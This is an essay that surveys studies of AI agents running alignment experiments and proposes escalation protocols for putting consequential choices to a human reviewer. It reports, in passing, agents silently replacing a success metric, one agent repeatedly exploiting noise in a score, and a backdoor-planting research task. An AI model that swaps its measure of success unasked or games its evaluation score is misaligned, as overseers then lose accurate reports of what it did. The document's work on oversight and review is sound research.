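# When AI agents running alignment experiments should put a decision to a human

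## AI agents that run alignment experiments, and the choices they make on the way

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as the people who build them intend. Much of it consists of experiments. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model will tell a user something false when the user puts pressure on it. She trains the model in a new way, questions it again, and compares its answers with those it gave before the training. She wants to know how the model will behave once many people use it for real work, but she cannot measure that in advance. She instead uses a proxy metric, a measurement that stands in for the one she wants, such as the share of dishonest answers on a fixed set of questions.

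By 2026, AI agents were running alignment experiments for hours or days at a stretch. An agent is a language model with tools that let it write and run code, start training jobs, read the results and act on them. An AI executor is an agent that carries out an experiment whose question a human has set. In doing so, it makes many choices that nobody specified beforehand, and a few of these can determine what the experiment finds. An escalation protocol is a set of rules under which the executor records its choices and puts the important ones to a human.

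### What the agents do and what humans keep

The main argument for handing alignment research to AI agents is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it alone. He was most hopeful about empirical alignment research, where people can judge a result much as they would in biology or physics, by asking whether the hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. He thought it would be harder to hand over conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking hard about it.

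The best-documented attempts so far are empirical. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked nine Claude agents to work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The humans chose the problem, the two models, the datasets and the metric. The agents proposed ideas, designed tests that needed little compute, trained models, analysed the data and posted their findings to a shared forum, for a total of 800 agent-hours. The team did not prescribe a sequence of steps. In development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale, agents had done worse with a fixed workflow than without one because it kept them from adapting the process to each idea.

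In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later set similar agents to work on ten known faults of language models, including deception. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, got a score from a separate evaluator, and tried again. In one run on deception, the agents made more than 150 attempts, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Based on this work, Chen and his co-authors propose a division of labour in which a human chooses or builds the benchmarks (the standard tests that produce the score), agents search for promising methods at a scale no human team could match, and humans then refine what the agents found.

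Other groups divide decisions between humans and agents in much the same way. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study from ordinary machine learning, lists the human interventions in one long project. They include the opening brief, a nudge towards bolder ideas when progress stalled, a rule that the agent must read its whole research log at the start of each session, and a change of benchmark. The case study classes all of these as strategic. The agent made all the tactical decisions, which in this case study include choosing hypotheses and interpreting results. That is a broad use of "tactical", because how someone interprets a result can matter as much to the finding as the question they began with.

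### Crisp tasks with fuzzy insides

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, sorts the research tasks that agents take on by how clearly one can tell a good output from a bad one. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output.

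Alignment research involves unusually many judgement calls. Someone who wants a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, because the benchmark measures roughly what they want. Alignment researchers need to know whether a deployed model will do something harmful that its makers did not intend, and they cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. They use proxy metrics instead, and have to judge what those metrics imply about the model.

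Bowkis and colleagues describe two stages of automation. In the first, agents optimise against alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor the outputs of other models. Humans set the targets and research directions, and combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own aims. In the later stage, agents propose new metrics and lines of research, and increasingly assemble the safety assessment too. Humans then act much like a funding body, judging the results, setting the high-level direction and deciding what to fund.

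Work in 2026 looks mostly like the early stage, though agents sometimes move into the later one without anyone having planned it. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact gives an example in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Its runs use four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours. In one run, the agents had to plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) and make it survive later training. The metric was too easy, and the agents reached its maximum at once. They then designed harder metrics and worked against those. The team regards this as by far its most successful run, and a repeat run went much the same way. However, the agents had replaced the measure of success without any human deciding that they should.

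For the question of escalation, the most useful passage in the Institute's paper concerns the early stage, where the humans seem to be firmly in charge. Tasks that look crisp, the authors observe, contain "many judgement calls about details". They take automated red teaming as their example, in which an agent attacks a model to see whether it can provoke bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the situation that might bring them out, how to interpret a given transcript, and how to present the results. None of this feels like a decision about whether the model is safe. But it shapes the larger judgements that humans think they have kept for themselves, such as whether the experiment was valid and whether two experiments that agree are really independent evidence. (The authors also expect agents' errors to be harder for reviewers to spot than human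 ones.)

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Demitri Africa, 2026) divides alignment work into specified execution, open-ended technical work within a domain, formalisation (turning a vague concern into a precise question) and strategic judgement. Running a set of benchmarks on a new model is specified execution, which in March 2026 Africa expected agents to take over almost entirely within 6 to 12 months. Defining deception precisely enough to test for it is formalisation, where he expected no step change within 18 months. These categories are sensible, but a single run can involve more than one. An agent that picks the score above which an answer counts as deceptive is deciding a small part of what deception means. This is easy to miss because the agent makes the choice while writing evaluation code, which looks like execution.

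People who work with research agents every day describe the same thing. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers from fields including AI, neuroscience and economics. The interviewees' agent runs lasted from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. Written plans were of limited help because they settled what the agent should work on, but not which ideas it should try first or what it should do when an instruction was unclear. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why. One complained of silent "forks in the road" where the agent could have gone five ways and picked one as a matter of taste. Another discovered by accident that the agent had capped a sample at 20 when the design called for 2,000.

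A choice point, or fork, is a moment at which the agent could reasonably go more than one way. Plain mistakes are not forks. One interviewee lost a whole experiment to a single wrong if-statement, and no escalation protocol would have caught that, since an agent does not raise an error it has not noticed. Forks also appear when something goes wrong outside the agent's control. *NORA* (2026) describes a research agent for geographic data that, when a dataset turns out to be unavailable, may look for another source, change the analysis, or even reframe the research question. Any of these might be reasonable, but if the agent reframes the question, the researcher gets an answer to a question she did not ask.

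### An invented experiment with 400 choices

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher wants to know whether her new fine-tuning method makes a language model less deceptive. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. She writes a one-page brief, gives it to an AI agent on Friday afternoon, and on Monday finds a report with a clear headline result.

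In the course of the weekend the agent made 400 choices. For 392 of them, a different choice would have left the finding as it was: file names, the order of the jobs, how to restart after a crash, the colours in the plots. The other 8 are consequential choices, which means that the finding, or what the finding means, could change if the agent had made them differently. In the invented experiment they are these:

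| Choice point | Ways the agent could reasonably go |
|---|---|
| Base model | Use a small model that trains quickly, or a larger one closer to what companies deploy |
| Data filter | Keep every training example, or drop the ones that look ambiguous |
| Deception test | Ask factual questions under pressure to lie, or set up role-plays in which lying pays |
| Judge prompt | Tell the model that grades the answers to flag any false statement, or only statements that the tested model contradicts elsewhere |
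| Scoring threshold | Count an answer as deceptive from a grade of 5 out of 10, or from 7 |
| Evasive answers | Count refusals and dodges as honest, count them as deceptive, or leave them out |
| Number of seeds | Train once, or several times from different random starting points (seeds) |
| Stopping time | Stop after a fixed amount of training, or when the deception score stops improving |

A competent human might pick any of the options. That makes the 8 hard to find afterwards, because a reader who checks the agent's code for errors will find none.

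The total of 400 choices is plausible. In the real deception run at Anthropic, each of the 150-odd attempts involved choosing a training objective, a way of building the data and a set of training parameters. Those choices alone add up to more than 400.

Settling the 8 choices in the brief works up to a point. Chen and colleagues did a good deal of this. They chose the model for their deception runs, Gemma-2-2B, by a written rule that its starting score on every test had to leave room for improvement without being so low that the model might lack the ability. They also chose the tests, kept one of them hidden from the agents, and read about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before admitting any benchmark. The agent cannot make a bad choice where humans have already chosen. But this took a lot of preparation, and it depended on public benchmarks for deception already existing. Some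 choices also arise only once the run is under way. The invented researcher could hardly have written a rule for evasive answers if she had no idea that her method would make the model evasive.

### The six parts of an escalation protocol

An agent escalates a choice when it puts the choice to a human instead of settling it alone. The human who decides is the reviewer, who in the invented experiment is the researcher herself. For escalation to work over a long weekend, it needs a rule for what counts as consequential, a log, a question, a human decision, a default option, and a check on the choices the agent did not escalate.

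As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a protocol that combines all six parts for alignment experiments. The closest thing in the alignment literature is a passing mention by Bowkis and colleagues of interfaces that require agents to flag important decision points. They list this among several ways to improve human review, and expect such measures to fall short on the hardest judgements. Most of the parts come from outside the alignment literature, mainly from general-purpose research agents and work on governing autonomous software.

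Rules for when to stop and ask are the most common. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that takes a project from idea to finished paper and lets the user choose how often it pauses. One setting stops it at three fixed checkpoints, another at six points where the designers think human input matters most. A separate mechanism pauses the agent when its estimated uncertainty passes a limit, and adjusts that limit based on how often the researcher has overruled the agent at that stage. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system with a semi-autonomous mode that can pause for human feedback, for example when the suggested next steps lead in incompatible directions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) takes its triggers from governance and requires an agent to escalate any action that the rules prohibit, that nobody can undo, or that the agent is unsure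 it may take. These last triggers would miss the choice of scoring threshold in the invented experiment, although that choice could reverse the finding. No rule forbids a threshold of 7, anyone can change it back, and the agent is sure it may pick one.

The decision log records the choices made in a run, the options the agent rejected and the reasons it gave. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes a simple version in which the agents were told to write down, after every session, what they had decided and why. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) proposes a fuller record for AI-controlled laboratory instruments, with the goal, the evidence, the candidate actions, the one selected, any human override and the outcome. It also explains that a count of logged actions is not very informative, because a fixed script can take thousands of measurements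 without any new high-level decision, while one decision can redirect a whole project.

In *Think Before You Act*, an agent's escalation message contains the action it intends, the rule that made it stop, and its reasoning about whether the action is allowed. Someone reviewing an experiment would need slightly different information: the options and how each might affect the result. The reviewer also has to make an actual decision, not just click "approve". Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that international scientists have called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval, but that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". They recommend that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of their systems, including experiments that evaluate risk, even as agents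 take over the work.

The invented run continues through Saturday night, while reviewers are asleep, so the agent needs a default option for what to do if no answer comes. *Traxia* (2026), a design for a platform on which agents publish research, sets a strict default. When an agent proposes a new project, its human researcher has a set period to respond, and the agent may proceed only if the researcher explicitly approves. Under such a rule, expensive hardware may stand idle until Monday. The agent could instead continue with the more cautious option and mark the result as provisional.

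Finally, someone has to review the choices the agent did not escalate, since a reviewer who sees only escalated choices cannot know what is missing. Two existing practices come close to this. Chen and colleagues had a second AI model scan the full record of every attempt after the run, and Arcadia Impact's team interrupts agents mid-run by copying the conversation and asking the copy what it is trying to achieve. Both groups were looking for cheating. Nobody seems to have used either method to look for honest choices that should have gone to a human, though neither would need much change. Arcadia's experience suggests that the check should not rely on the researcher's impression of the run. In one case, a researcher who knew the task well reported that everything had gone smoothly, but the check-ins then showed that one agent had spent more than ten submissions in a row exploiting noise in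 the score.

There are two main doubts about this arrangement. The first is alert fatigue, in which reviewers stop reading requests carefully because they receive so many, most of them unimportant. The second is that the agent may refer the wrong choices to a human. In the invented experiment, the researcher could spend her weekend answering questions about plots and restarts and never hear about the scoring threshold.

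## Which choices can change what an experiment finds

In the invented experiment, 8 of the agent's 400 choices could change the finding. Picking out those 8 requires some idea of how a choice can alter a result, and a way to check whether a particular choice did.

### Six ways to alter a result

An agent can change a result by choosing what to measure, which data and models to include, how to score the outputs, how to analyse the scores, when to stop, and which results to report. The best evidence comes from safety benchmarks, because researchers have repeatedly rerun them under different choices.

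An experiment can measure something other than what it was meant to measure. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether a scaffold, a program that wraps a model and splits up or checks its work, changes how safely the model behaves. One of his measures was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test questions he had registered in advance turned out to ask things like whether the model has a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models). These test what a model knows about AI, so he replaced them with opinion questions in which the user pushes for a particular answer. Otherwise, he would have published precise figures for sycophancy that measured knowledge of AI instead.

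The choice of models can reverse a conclusion. One of Gringras's scaffolds, called map-reduce, breaks a question into parts, gives each part to a separate call of the model, and combines the answers. On identical sycophancy questions, this scaffold cut Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The choice of test data matters too. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. On average, the judge classed 17.5% of responses to copyright requests as harmful, and none of the responses to harassment requests.

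Zhang mainly studied scoring. Most safety benchmarks use a second language model as a judge, with a prompt that tells it what counts as harmful. Zhang wrote 12 versions of this prompt with the same definition of harm and gave them all to the same judge model. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Most of the variation came from surface wording, such as whether the prompt described the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". The effect depended heavily on the model being tested, and for GPT-4.1 the range was only 2.1 percentage points.

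Whether the choice of judge matters depends partly on whether the experiment uses the average or the individual verdicts. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety, security and privacy tests, scored everything with two judge models and found near-perfect agreement between the overall scores. But individual verdicts can differ even when overall scores agree. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then changed the judging criteria to put accuracy first. The overall score moved by half a point, but 26.9% of the individual outcomes changed. Many of these would have changed anyway, since rerunning the original setup changed 21.2%.

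Analysis choices, even those made after the scores are in, can reverse a finding. Gringras's main analysis found that a scaffold with a built-in critic lowered safety slightly, by 0.8 points. He also reran the analysis in 384 ways, varying nine choices and using five of the six models. In 74.2% of these versions, the same scaffold significantly improved safety.

Yorke again provides the closest evidence on the choice of when to stop. She ran the default judge setup three times, unchanged, and ranked GPT-4.1 mini on a leaderboard of 28 models after each run. It came 11th, then 7th, then 11th. An agent that ran the judge once could report either rank, and an agent that stopped as soon as it liked the answer would report 7th. The same problem can arise in the invented experiment if the agent stops training when the deception score stops improving, because it may mistake an unusually lucky score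 for a good place to stop.

Reporting only the best result has a similar effect. Suppose that all 150 attempts in Anthropic's deception run had been equally good, with a true deception rate of 30%, and that each score came from a separate sample of 500 questions. The best attempt would look about 5 percentage points better than it was by luck alone. This is a good reason to keep a test hidden from the agents, as Chen and colleagues did, and to report how many attempts came before the winning one.

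### Why small edits can matter so much

None of these choices needs much code. A judge prompt is a few sentences, and the number of repeats is a single digit. Suh and colleagues' interviews show how easily a researcher can miss choices like this.

The 12 participants used coding agents daily or almost daily. Each completed a background survey and a video interview of 40 to 70 minutes, and the team coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Some of the decisions that participants had trouble reconstructing were strategic. One participant saw an agent discard promising hypotheses without visible reasoning. Others were implementation details, which were harder to catch by checking the plan. One engineer confirmed that the agent had followed the intended plan and only later found an implementation error that had affected the result.

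A single number can change what an experiment finds, such as the sample limit of 20 where the design called for 2,000. If the true rate of a behaviour is 30%, an estimate of it has a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 2,000 answers and about 10 with 20. With 20 answers before training and 20 after, a drop from 30% to 18% would be hard to tell from chance. An equally small error, a wrong if-statement, ruined another participant's experiment, and the participant caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

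Gringras had a similar problem with a regular expression, a pattern that a program uses to find text. A bug in the expression created a 48-point gap between scores, and the gap had no basis in the models' answers. He found the bug by reading the raw responses next to their scores.

The if-statement and the regular expression were mistakes rather than forks, but like the sample limit, they show that the size of a code change is a poor guide to its consequences. An agent might write hundreds of lines to restart jobs after a crash without affecting the finding. A reviewer who looks first at the biggest edits will spend most of her time on code like that.

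Interviews with 12 heavy users cannot show how often agents make such choices unnoticed. They do show that the problem affects how people work. Every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they could not. (The team went on to build Atlas, a tool for reviewing long runs.)

### What happens when many AI analysts get the same data

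Giving many agents the same task shows more directly how much an agent's choices matter. Researchers have done this with human analysts for years. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same dataset to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the soccer data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made all the other choices itself. The study ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and passed 3,303 of them (67%). Agents whose analyses passed still disagreed about whether the hypothesis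 was supported, and on the voter survey they disagreed about the direction of the effect.

The team also told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and told others to look hard for analyses that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. The auditor narrowed the gap but did not close it. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference by comparison. The researcher's one-page brief in the invented experiment can therefore change the result if it asks the agent to show that her method works.

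Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, looked more closely at where the disagreement comes from. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it shrank by 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents on that question. On another question, the choice between taking the absolute value of a statistic and keeping its sign, which can be a difference of one function call in code, was enough to move the typical estimate from a rise of 1.6% a year to a fall of 0.6%.

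Agents may not be able to settle these choices among themselves. When other AI agents reviewed the reports, the analysts changed many of their choices, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. When the analysts saw the five top-rated reports, the estimates within some groups became much closer, mostly because the analysts copied what they saw. Of the analysts that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents can also come from a shared habit. In a smaller test with OpenAI's agents, 34 of 35 chose to count shares, so their estimates barely differed, but this does not make share volume the right measure.

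In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) extracted the choices from the code of 204 of the AI analyses of the soccer data and 19 analyses by human teams. They found 317 forks, though this count varies somewhat when the extraction is repeated. Only 17 were both common, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them, and contested, meaning that the analyses were substantially split between options. The fork most strongly associated with the final verdict was how to calculate the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. Few readers would think to ask about this technical choice. The association is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the choices at random. The written reports also omitted 7 to 9% of the decisions in the code.

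None of these studies was an alignment experiment, and the agents all started from finished data. An agent running an alignment experiment also produces the data, by training models and questioning them, so it probably faces more choices. But these studies suggest that a few choices account for most of the variation in results, so a human could plausibly make those few decisions even in a run that contains hundreds.

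### Measuring consequence with a multiverse analysis

Multiverse analysis means rerunning an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices to see which ones move the result. It turns the question "is this choice consequential?" into something one can measure. Gao and Xiao had AI agents do this for ten published studies in business and economics, in five steps:

1. **Reproduce the original result.** Otherwise a later difference might come from a broken setup instead of a different choice.
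2. **List the forks and the options at each.** One agent read the paper, data and code of each study and found between 10 and 28 forks, with 138 to 266 options in total.
3. **Remove the invalid options before seeing any results.** A second agent graded every option. Across the ten studies it rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.
4. **Run the combinations.** Trying all of them would have taken far too long, so the second agent picked the four to eight forks it considered most consequential and fixed the rest at a sensible default. This still produced 1,755 estimates.
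5. **Compare the results.** For each option, one calculates how often the original conclusion survives.

Gao and Xiao count a conclusion as surviving if the effect has the same direction as in the published study and is still statistically significant. If $S(o)$ is the share of combinations with option $o$ in which the conclusion survives, then the consequence of a fork is

$$\max_o S(o) - \min_o S(o).$$

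The invalidation rate of a choice, or fork, is how much less often the conclusion survives when one option is replaced with another. In one study, the conclusion survived in 58% of the combinations of choices that used the published definition of the outcome, and in 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The invalidation rate of that fork is therefore 56 percentage points, and accepting the conclusion depends on accepting the published definition.

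For most of the ten studies, the effect generally kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. In two of them, no combination of choices supported the published conclusion. The choices that could most easily overturn a conclusion were mostly not mentioned in the published text. This sample of ten studies, only five of them drawn at random, can't establish how fragile published research is in general, but it does suggest that authors' own write-ups are a poor guide to which choices matter. The work was inexpensive, at a median of $56 per study, and took a median of about three hours of agent time.

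Gringras's 384 reruns are a multiverse analysis of an AI safety experiment. He also ran a smaller one with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of treating unreadable answers. A multiverse analysis can strengthen a finding as well as weaken it. The critic scaffold's effect depended on the analysis, but the harm from the map-reduce scaffold was statistically significant in all 18 combinations.

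### A fork about what "deception" means

The scoring threshold in the invented experiment shows what a consequential choice looks like up close. A judge model grades each answer from 0 to 10. It gives outright lies a 7 or more, and gives a 5 or 6 to answers that are partly misleading, such as a true statement that leaves out the one fact the user needs. The agent has to choose between thresholds of 5 and 7. These are the invented results:

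| What counts as deceptive | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies and partly misleading answers (5 and up) | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Lies only (7 and up) | 12% | 11% | −1 point |
| Partly misleading answers only (5 or 6) | 18% | 7% | −11 points |

The third row, which is the difference between the first two, shows that the new method removed more than half of the partly misleading answers but almost none of the lies. If the test has 500 questions, a 1-point change is well within the noise and a 12-point change is well outside it. So the agent reports that the method works if the threshold is 5, and that it has no detectable effect if the threshold is 7.

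More data would not settle which threshold is right. A test with 50,000 questions would show whether the 1-point drop is real, but the two rows would still lead to different conclusions because they measure different things. The result is useful to the researcher if she is worried about models that steer users with half-truths, but not if she is worried about models that lie about what they have done. The number of seeds is a different kind of choice, because more seeds are better and the only reason to use fewer is the cost.

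This is why the definition of a consequential choice includes choices that change what the finding means. Zhang draws a similar distinction about judge prompts, arguing that their disagreement shows safety benchmarks are under-specified, which is not the same as inaccurate. A multiverse analysis would flag the threshold as consequential, but it could not determine which option to use, and averaging the two rows would give a drop of 6.5 points, which describes neither row. If someone told the researcher about this choice, she could report the whole table, which would be a better finding than either headline.

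### What a multiverse analysis misses

A multiverse analysis can only compare options that somebody listed. In a human study with a design much like Gao and Xiao's, 58% of the teams worked with relative changes from one period to the next. None of Gao and Xiao's 150 AI agents did, though how their instructions described the task may partly explain this. Fixed lists written by humans have gaps too. Of the forks that Balaji and colleagues extracted from the soccer analyses, 60% of the most frequently visited were not on the list that Bertran's team had drawn up for the same data.

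The problem is likely to be worse for choices about concepts. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) points out that one can find the decisions in a data analysis by looking at its pipeline, but for an open-ended question it is unclear even what kinds of decisions to look for. In the invented experiment, an agent could easily list thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 without ever considering whether to look for deception over a long conversation instead of in single answers.

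Compute time is the next limit. Gao and Xiao's reruns took little of it because the data already existed. The 8 choices in the invented experiment have 384 combinations (the match with Gringras's number is a coincidence). Some of these take very little compute to compare. The agent can change the threshold or the treatment of evasive answers using the answers it has saved, and a new judge prompt only requires grading them again. But a different base model, data filter or stopping time requires more training. With two options for each of these three, and five seeds for each combination, the researcher would need 40 training runs. At six hours each on a single machine, the runs would take ten days, while the original experiment took a weekend.

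Gao and Xiao had an agent select four to eight forks to rerun for each study. Rerunning only the choices that seem important is sensible but partly circular, because someone has to guess which choices are consequential before measuring their effects. If a fork stays fixed at its default, the reruns can't show whether it matters.

Finally, some choices matter only in combination. If the agent changes one choice at a time, it won't notice when a finding survives each single change but fails when two are combined. Running all the combinations solves this if someone looks at more than averages. Suppose the invented finding holds with the first judge prompt if evasive answers count as honest, and with the second if they count as deceptive, but fails in the other two cases. Each option then has a survival rate of 50%, so both forks have an invalidation rate of zero, even though switching either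 one always changes whether the finding holds. Real effects can cancel in the same way. The map-reduce scaffold made Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less sycophantic, but the average change across the two models was 1 point.

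## Rules for deciding what the agent must raise

A multiverse analysis measures how much each choice matters, but only after the reruns are done. The agent has to decide during the run whether to ask, and it cannot ask about everything. In the invented experiment, which ran over a weekend, answering 400 questions at half an hour each would take the researcher 200 hours, or five working weeks.

The researcher could give the agent four main kinds of rule. She can list the decisions that only she may make, require the agent to report any departure from a written plan, tell it in general terms to use its judgement, or set a numerical threshold.

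### A fixed list of reserved decisions

The geographic research agent in *NORA* runs on its own but pauses at nine fixed points. It interviews the user at the start, lets the user pick the research idea, and asks before any download that is very large or needs a login or access key. It needs explicit approval before it substitutes synthetic data for real data. It also pauses for guidance in each round of automated review, when a step has broken the pipeline's rules, before it turns its findings into a paper, before it produces certain figures, and before final submission.

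A list works well for decisions that matter in almost any study. In one test, an agent predicting crime rates in Atlanta could not access the city's crime data. It flagged the gap instead of making up data, and the researcher supplied the file.

Another test showed that a list of checkpoints can miss an important decision. The agent was using old street-level photographs to measure how high the ground floors of houses stand in a flood-prone New Jersey town. It took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a free public map that was missing many of the town's buildings. As a result, it overlooked about 80 photographs it could have used, which affected every later statistic. None of the nine checkpoints covers the choice of a freely available dataset. The researcher stepped in about a dozen times during the study, and nine of those interventions were critical. Only one of the nine, refusing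 a request for an access key, was clearly a response to something the agent had asked. In the others, the researcher volunteered an instruction, a pointer or a fix. This worked because the researcher was watching, whereas the researcher in the invented example is not watching at 3 a.m. on Sunday.

The biggest advantage of a list is that software outside the agent can enforce it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing the human checkpoints into a specification that a separate control layer applies, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's self-restraint. However, this only works for events that the control layer can detect. It can block a payment or a download, because each passes through a tool, but it would miss a scoring threshold set at 7 instead of 5 in a script that the agent is allowed to write.

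This may be partly why people tend to reserve the same few kinds of action. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) surveyed a public collection of agent loops, which are instructions that let an agent keep working without a person prompting each step. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial, external or in a live system. A researcher could add "any decision about scoring" to her list, but that would cover the threshold along with dozens of small details, such as how to format the judge's output.

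### Departures from a written plan

Another option is to approve a written plan and have the agent report any departure from it. The main advantage is that the plan is written before the results are known. If an agent changes its measure of success after seeing a disappointing score, it has to report the change to the researcher.

In one test, the geographic agent studied how errors in elevation data affect maps of small hollows in the landscape. Its target, set in advance, was a correlation above 0.40 between its new measure and independent observations of surface water. It got 0.16 with one set of observations and 0.25 with another, then rebuilt the paper around three findings the data supported. That may well have been right, and the agent's report included the null results. But a reader needs to know that the paper's main point changed after the agent missed its original target.

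In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version for computational materials science. A human approves an experiment plan, one agent carries it out, and a separate agent, the Auditor, checks the work. The Auditor checks whether the calculations and code still match the approved plan, and whether the first agent has silently dropped any tasks or evaluation criteria. It also checks that the current goal still fits the original question and that the evidence supports the claims.

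Events that trigger an audit include a major milestone, repeated failures, contradictory evidence, a new scientific claim, heavy spending on compute, and an attempt to end the research. Only one of an audit's seven possible outcomes is to ask a human. In the others, the Auditor lets the work continue, requests a missing test, revises the plan, reconsiders the goal, rejects a claim, or goes back to an earlier state.

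Fei and colleagues tried this on a study of copper-zinc alloys, which industry uses as catalysts for making methanol. The study took several weeks and 13,679 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file). Humans intervened 16 times. Nine of these interventions were approvals at forks in the work, on questions such as which proposal to pursue, whether to accept calculations that had levelled off without meeting the strict criterion for convergence, and whether to extend the study to zinc-rich alloys.

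The most interesting decision concerned the draft's central claim, that formate, a chemical involved in the reaction, draws zinc to the surface on one crystal face of copper and drives it below the surface on another. The Auditor noticed that the system's calculations for the two faces also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. A human approved moving compute from a less important calculation to a series of calculations at matched coverage. These showed that sparse formate draws zinc to the surface on both faces, so the claim was wrong. The human only had to approve the computing time, because the Auditor had already found the flaw.

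This is encouraging, but it was a single run, and Fei and colleagues did not compare their system with other research agents. Nobody knows how many consequential choices went unaudited.

A plan also doesn't cover most forks. The invented researcher's one-page brief doesn't mention a scoring threshold, so an agent that picks 7 hasn't departed from it. A longer plan would cover more of the forks that matter, but it would also produce more trivial departures, because every crash and workaround changes something. A human's approval may also be weak evidence that the plan is good. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* cites evidence that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and recommends putting the human checkpoint at the irreversible step instead of the routine one. That is hard to apply in research, where the decisive step often looks routine.

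### The agent's own judgement

The easiest rule to write is a sentence in the brief, such as "ask me if anything important comes up". It covers situations that nobody foresaw, like the evasive answers in the invented experiment.

The instruction doesn't specify whether "important" means expensive, dangerous, difficult or decisive for the result. The researcher can't tell which standard the agent applied, or whether it applied the same one on Friday and on Sunday. If it asks her nothing all weekend, she doesn't know whether anything important happened.

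In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare their method with several baselines, one of which prompts a model to consider whether it feels confident enough to act or should ask a question first. They note that prompting does get models to ask, but that earlier work found the resulting strategies often suboptimal. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) write that agents without explicit criteria ask too much about details with little impact and too little about critical missing information.

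### The simple threshold rule

A numerical threshold at least makes the standard explicit. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for how agents should contact people, requires an agent to ask a human when its confidence in its next planned action falls below a set limit, when the action has irreversible effects (such as deleting a database or transferring funds), or when it gets stuck in a loop or exceeds a maximum number of steps. For an experiment, the natural equivalent of the step limit is a budget for compute or money.

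This rule makes sense for an agent that books travel or manages a server, where the action itself causes the harm. In an experiment, the harm usually comes from a false belief that the researcher forms afterwards, and the action that leads to it can be otherwise harmless. The scoring threshold determines whether the method appears to work, but choosing it sets off none of the three triggers, because the agent is confident in its choice and can easily reverse it.

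Each trigger has its own problem here. Confidence in the next action mostly reflects what the model usually does, as with the OpenAI agents that nearly all counted shares, and is a poor guide to what a given researcher wants. Reversibility only helps if someone knows there was a choice to reverse. Once the report has a clear headline and doesn't mention the threshold, nobody is likely to go back and change the threshold. How expensive an action is has little to do with how much harm it does if it misleads the researcher.

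Under the same rule, the agent would also raise choices that don't matter. It would ask how to restart a crashed job if it was unsure, and it would ask before permanently deleting temporary files. In the invented experiment, the researcher could answer a dozen such questions and still not hear about the scoring threshold.

### Weighing an answer against the cost of asking

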